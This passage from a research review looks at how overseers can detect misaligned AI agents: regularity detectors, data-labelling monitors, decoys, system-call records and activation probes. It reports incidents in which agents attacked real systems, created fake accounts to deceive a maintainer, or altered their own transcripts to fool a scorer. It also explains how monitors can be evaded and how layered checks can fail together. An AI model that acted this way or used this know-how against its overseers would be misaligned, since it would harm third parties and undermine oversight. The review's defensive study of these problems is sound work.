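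The errors were often large. In one test, the models had to answer 1 with a probability of 70% and 0 otherwise. When each answer came from a separate call, most models were off by around 30 percentage points (a total variation distance of about 0.3), as they would be if they nearly always answered 1. By Chakraborty and colleagues' estimate, a detector that had the correct frequencies would need about 11 independent sessions to detect the difference.

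When two of the models wrote many numbers in one response, their errors could be too small to detect in short runs but unmistakable in runs of more than 1,000. A single agent session might therefore look normal even if many sessions pooled together would not.

Models can also miss a target distribution when writing ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues asked models to write 1,000 medical quiz questions each, with the correct answer equally likely to be A, B, C or D. GPT-OSS-120B made C the correct answer in 54.6% of its questions and A in 4.5%.

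*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De et al., 2026) tested a task closer to an agent's work. A model acted as a security guard that could inspect one of four servers each time, and was told to choose each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit any pattern. Against a perfectly random guard, an attacker who always chose the same server would succeed 75% of the time. The three Gemini models could work out that random inspection was best, but each inspected one server so rarely that an attacker who knew which one would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

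Part of the cause may be the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Gu and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B had to pick a digit from 0 to 9 at random, it gave one digit a probability of 66%, while the version without this training gave each digit between 5% and 14%.

In their most relevant result for sequence-based detectors, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked each digit about equally often when it could see all its earlier choices, but it tended to jump away from the digit it had just chosen. A detector that counted only how often each digit appeared would have found little wrong, while one that recorded which digit followed which could have found a pattern.

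An overseer shouldn't count on the weakness these results show, because prompting can reduce it. The newest models in the two studies include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and current models may do better. Gu and colleagues also found that strong models could convert random numbers they were given into a required distribution. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the failures to poor execution rather than a lack of knowledge, and presents a prompting method that reduces them without outside tools. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) presents another method for coin flips.

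More importantly, a misaligned agent may not need to sample deliberately. The profile is built from the same model's behavior, so the agent's ordinary steps already have roughly the right frequencies. Poor sampling would matter if the agent had to imitate a different model or spread harmful actions across sessions in precise proportions. None of these studies tested how well a model can match a profile of its own tool calls.

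### Reckless or strategic?

A reckless agent pursues its assigned task without enough regard for the harm it causes, while a strategic agent acts to avoid being caught by its overseers. Deliberate mimicry requires strategic behavior, so it matters whether the agents in the 2026 incidents were reckless or strategic.

Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned exercise in its four incidents. It describes the behavior as recklessness combined with biased reasoning. Mythos 5 kept stating that the internet it had reached was simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same tool results one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly treated the results as real.

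Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack when it concluded that its environment was real, but it continued in most reruns.

One result hints at behavior closer to strategy. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 session at various points and asked the model about possible real-world harm. The model acknowledged it 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the question came with an assurance that no operator would read the answer. Anthropic considers the effect modest. It suggests that the model's account of its actions depends somewhat on who will read it, but it is far from evidence that the model arranged its actions to avoid detection.

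The incident at AISI involved more deception. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models were off. The Record, a news site, quotes AISI as seeing signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors". But the fake accounts were meant to fool the maintainer, and deceiving the target of an attack doesn't require looking normal to an overseer.

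Järviniemi and colleagues replayed this incident in a simulation and added up to 16 statements to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With all 16 statements included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. In another 25 runs, the notes also contained a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three. When the researchers asked the model directly, it often said that an attack would harm a real person. They believe the most likely explanation is "motivated reasoning", in which the model's wish to finish the task biases its conclusions.

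That explanation relies heavily on the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify either. A model that wanted to hide a strategic aim might also leave it out of its reasoning.

Other tests have produced some strategic behavior. In simulations described by Anthropic, agents altered records and hid a code change. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), recounts a training episode in which a model reasoned about avoiding detection by the system that graded it. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed cases of four leading models sabotaging research. These results make strategic concealment a realistic concern, but they don't show that any model has tried to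 match a profile of normal behavior.

The known incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only misbehavior that someone noticed. They will contain few cases of successful concealment, however common it is.

### What pooled records revealed

Anthropic found its incidents by searching session transcripts. After a first scan of about 141,000, it discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts of sessions with internet access. One of them contained an incident from January 2026, which Anthropic identified only in August.

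Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Those incidents involved seven runs, about one in every 69 million transcripts searched. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI scanned around 40,000 of its own past transcripts.

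Searches like these make it risky for a model to repeat the same misbehavior in many sessions, because an overseer who discovers one instance knows what to look for in the rest. They are less useful against a single harmful act that is over before anyone reads the log. The Anthropic search relied on known signs of a particular problem, not on statistical irregularity, so it doesn't show that an anomaly detector would have found the same seven runs.

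### Passing a monitor by accident

A harmful trace can pass a monitor even if the model doesn't try to deceive it. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught its past incidents. The monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught such behavior, but those that read a model's reasoning after a session would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Because the model had repeatedly described its environment as simulated, these monitors judged that no real harm was occurring.

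This monitor judged the content of the reasoning, not the order of the actions, so its failure wasn't a mimicry attack in Wagner and Soto's sense. But the practical result was similar, because the overseer would have received no alert about a seriously harmful session.

### Has anyone tested the question directly?

A direct test would measure whether a misaligned agent can do harm while a detector trained on ordinary traces accepts its actions as normal. No published study appears to have done this. Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often models attacked, but not whether the order of their actions looked unusual. Dang tested Praetor against adaptive attackers, but these were outsiders trying to hijack a trustworthy model. Singh's monitors counted confirmed violations instead of unusual sequences.

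## What can overseers check besides regularity?

An agent can break a rule by doing something it has done many times before. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs exactly the same upload command. A detector that learned from ordinary copies and uploads may find nothing unusual, but a rule against sending confidential data outside the company forbids the second upload.

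Besides enforcing rules, overseers can use records that the agent didn't write, plant decoys, or monitor the model's internal activity. None of these checks requires the harmful action to be unusual, but each has its own blind spots.

### Rules that follow the data

Tether, a monitor for agents that type commands into a computer, attaches a label such as "public" or "secret" to every file. A copy inherits the label of the original, so if an agent copies a secret inventory over a status report, the report becomes secret too. The label survives any number of further copies, whereas an event drops out of a sequence-based detector's short window after a few steps.

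To apply the labels, Tether has to find out what each command does:

1. It runs the command on a temporary copy of the file system and holds back any network requests.
2. It records the system calls and translates them into basic actions, such as read, copy and upload.
3. It checks these actions against the rules and the current labels.
4. If the rules allow everything, it makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

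Agent-Sentry also tracks where data came from, but it relies on the agent's own model to label the sources. Tether works from system calls and is designed for an untrustworthy model that knows the rules, so its protection applies to misaligned agents as well as hijacked ones.

System calls don't show which data went where, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as possibly containing data from the first. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing real transfers.

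Sistla and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved seven properties of the rules, including that secret data can't reach an outside host through any permitted sequence of actions, however long. The proofs don't cover the translation of system calls into basic actions. The researchers tested that step with randomly generated commands and an AI agent told to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none after the researchers fixed the gaps it had exposed, though they used only ten tasks.

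They then compared Tether with Auto Mode, a language-model monitor in Claude Code, on recorded traces from two benchmarks. The traces included 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless runs.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | False positives, MonitoringBenchHonest | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | False positives, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
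| Auto Mode with Tether's rules | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

The 100% applies only to traces in which Tether could model every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the traces in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena require a person or a language model to judge the content. For example, an agent might add malicious code to a file that it has permission to edit. Many other traces involve background processes or databases, which Tether can currently stop only by banning them, and a ban would also stop harmless work that needs them.

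The results may also be somewhat optimistic because the researchers refined the rules on benchmark traces. Writing good rules for a new setting can take a long time. The researchers note that the security community took around five years to develop practical rules for SELinux, a security system for Linux.

Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms remain a problem when attacks are rare. At a 2% attack rate, Tether's overall false-positive rate of 4.7% would give it a precision of about 30%, even if it caught every attack. But some of the false alarms might interest an overseer. Of the 74 harmless traces that Tether blocked, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task hadn't called for.

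### When a rule depends on an estimate

Some rules depend on facts that nobody knows for certain, such as whether a message is confidential. Suppose a classifier gives one message a 45% chance of being confidential and another a 25% chance. A monitor that ignores anything below 50% will let an agent send both, although the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 70%.

The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by carrying the probabilities through the whole trace. It calculates an upper limit on the risk of breaking a rule and blocks the action if that limit is too high.

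In one of their examples, an agent runs a redaction tool on file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to another company. File A has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, file B has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272

But the tool may fail precisely when file A is sensitive, which raises the chance that sensitive data remain in it from 9% to 10%. If this never happens when file B is sensitive, the total risk is 10% + 20% = 30%. An overseer who blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would allow the transfer under the first calculation and block it under the second.

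Finding the exact worst case takes too long for large traces, so the monitor uses an approximation that can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it. On traces from two agent benchmarks, the approximation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. The monitor blocked every action whose worst-case risk was above the chosen limit, and at least 98% of the actions it blocked were above that limit. A method that assumed independence missed 4% to 17% of the actions above the limit on one benchmark, even when it used the highest estimate for each input.

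These tests show that the calculation works, but not how many real leaks it would prevent, because the input probabilities were randomly generated. The tests also assume that an attacker can't make the classifier or the redaction tool fail more often. In long traces that combine many files, the upper limit can approach 100%, and the monitor would then block nearly everything.

The monitor also needs an accurate description of what each tool does. Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that vague descriptions could allow mimicry attacks, and they cite Wagner and Soto. Even a monitor that doesn't use a normal profile can then let a harmful action pass, because it has the wrong description of the action's effects.

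### Records from outside the agent

Checks of an agent's transcript can fail if the agent alters the transcript. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful alterations. The alterations it found were small, but METR couldn't rule out better ones that it had missed.

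This is more deliberate than anything Anthropic reported from its own four incidents. Altering a transcript is different from a mimicry attack, in which the record is accurate but looks normal. The risk of such tampering is a strong reason to keep records that the agent can't write to.

System calls are one such record. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much system calls add to an agent's own records. The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles every system call. King and colleagues ran 4,047 sessions of an agent, each in a separate container (an isolated environment on the computer), and recorded the system calls along with the agent's transcript and list of tools. They then trained or prompted ten detectors to find attacks from the agent's records, the system calls or both.

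The value of each record depended on the kind of attack. These are the average AUROCs of the ten detectors for some of the 12 kinds:

| Kind of attack | Agent's records | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking data through logs | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reading credentials directly | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Planting instructions in retrieved material | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

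System calls helped most in detecting data leaks through logs, because the transcript showed neither the credential theft nor the log write. System calls alone were much worse than the agent's records for detecting instructions planted in retrieved material, because that attack changed text without causing distinctive system calls.

The detectors also worked on unfamiliar attacks. When King and colleagues left a whole family of attacks out of training, a detector called XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.75 with system calls alone and 0.85 with the agent's records added. The best result was 0.92, from a small language model trained to read summaries of the system calls. That model and two other detectors did worse with the agent's records added, so more evidence doesn't always help a detector.

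Most of these detectors used summaries such as the count and rate of each system call. Neural networks that read the raw stream of calls did worse. On the most informative measures, the typical harmless session closely resembled the typical attack, and the two groups differed mainly in sessions with extreme values. An attack without those extremes might therefore be much harder to detect.

Some detectors relied on quirks of the agent's software. One detector's AUROC fell to 0.66 when King and colleagues tested it on a different agent. It had learned to rely on the number of temporary files, which the original agent always created and the new one often didn't.

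The study counted a session as an attack only if the recorded evidence showed the attack's effect. The scores therefore don't cover attacks that leave no such evidence, including some that only change the content a tool returns. The study also involved outside attackers and malicious users rather than misaligned models. The system calls came from outside the agent's transcript, but the recorder ran inside the agent's container, and King and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't tamper with the recorder.

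### Decoys that legitimate work never touches

A decoy is a tool or password with no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) added three fake tools to an agent's list and planted five fake credentials in its environment. They gave the tools obviously malicious names so that an agent doing honest work would have no reason to call them. AgentShield also checks tool-call arguments against a list of approved values, such as known bank accounts, much as some older detectors checked the arguments of system calls.

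Across tests of four models, the list of approved values triggered 458 times and the fake tools 82 times. One of the models, Llama 3.3, never called a fake tool. The fake credentials contributed little because the test agents didn't browse the files where an agent might find them.

AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 harmless runs, which suggests a true rate below 0.8%. But the runs covered only 97 tasks, each run five times with GPT-4o-mini. If the repetitions added no new information, the rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. The result also depends on a complete list of approved values, since any legitimate recipient missing from the list would set off an alarm.

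AgentShield's detection rate for successful attacks is less certain. Rassul and Rashid report 90.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 100% for GPT-5-mini, but their counts of successful attacks conflict. For GPT-5-mini, they give 125 in one place and none in another.

AgentShield was also tested against attacks written with knowledge of how it works. It missed seven of the 84 that succeeded, all because of gaps in its checks on arguments. Agents sometimes called the fake tools even when the planted text warned about them.

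That last result may not apply to a capable misaligned agent, which might recognize an obviously malicious tool as a trap or not need it. A less obvious decoy would be harder to recognize, but an honest agent might then use it by mistake. An agent's failure to use a decoy is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, although its use of one can be strong evidence that something is wrong.

### Reading the model's internal activity

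As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A monitor can look for signs of trouble in these numbers even when the agent's actions and written reasoning look normal.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic considers this increasingly important. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. A monitor that reads only a model's output may therefore miss more of what led to an action.

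The simplest internal monitors are activation probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), they add almost no computation, because the model has already computed the activations. Combining probes with language-model classifiers reduced computation and errors in monitoring for misuse.

Training a probe requires examples of what it should detect, and realistic examples of misaligned agents are scarce. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested an alternative that requires no additional training. They selected individual neurons in a model by what activates them. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers, and harmful text is easier to detect than a harmful aim behind ordinary actions.

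Other tools translate activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct it from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation. It doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand, but the descriptions did become more informative during training.

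Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The method could help researchers distinguish better alignment from better recognition of tests, which Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't do. It also helped auditing agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

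Lindsey writes that the concern about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate, and deploy monitors of internal activity. A monitor might misread an activation, or a model might represent a harmful plan in a way the monitor hasn't learned to recognize. The monitor also needs access to the model's activations, which a company using another developer's model usually doesn't have.

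### What regularity scores still add

A regularity score requires much less preparation because an overseer can learn a profile from ordinary traces without writing rules about data, collecting attacks or getting access to activations. The check is also fast, which matters most when it has to finish before an action takes effect. Praetor typically delays a tool call by only a few milliseconds, while the probabilistic monitor took a few hundred milliseconds on average to check a trace. Some other checks also have low overhead. AgentShield adds less than 50 milliseconds per call, and probes need very little compute.

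Regularity scores can flag problems nobody thought to forbid. An agent stuck in a loop may not access a secret file or a decoy, but its repeated steps can still look unusual. A step like Mythos 5's search for cryptocurrency can also look unusual, even if no rule prohibits it.

Regularity scores can also stop attackers who don't adapt. For example, a planted instruction that makes an agent call a tool it has never used can be easy to catch, as some of Praetor's results showed. A more careful attacker could still evade the score, but would have fewer actions to choose from.

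### When combined checks fail together

The benefit of combining checks depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose two checks each miss 10 of 100 attacks, and either one can raise an alarm. Together they miss about one attack if their misses are independent, but still miss ten if they miss the same ones. False alarms also accumulate, so two checks that each flag 2% of harmless sessions will together flag between 2% and 4%.

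Repeating a check may add almost nothing. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the example of running the same redaction tool twice on the same file. If the tool fails 10% of the time, the risk stays at 10% after the second run, because the tool will miss the same personal information it missed the first time. The risk would fall to 1% if the two runs were independent.

Different checks can also fail together if they depend on the same record. If a transcript is falsified, a regularity score and a language model that both read it may both accept it. Adding a record of system calls helps because it comes from a different source. In the study by King and colleagues, detectors that used both records had an average AUROC of at least 0.83 on every kind of attack, including preference manipulation, for which neither record was enough alone. But the attackers in that study weren't trying to disguise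 both records at once. An adaptive attacker would look for an action that satisfies every check, so checks that make independent mistakes on ordinary attacks may all fail on that action.

The order of the checks also matters. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer of its internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. If each layer examines only what the previous one flagged, an attack that the probes miss never reaches a person. Sending a random sample of unflagged sessions to the later layers would catch some of these misses and let the overseer estimate how common they are.

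Most of these checks are weakest against harm in the content of permitted work. An agent that puts a subtle flaw in code it was asked to write may follow its usual steps, move no secret data, make ordinary system calls and touch no decoy. A language model that compares the work with the user's goal, as AlignmentCheck does with an agent's actions, might detect the flaw if it is given the code. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding such a model to Tether, but the guarantee would then hold only if the model assessed the content correctly.
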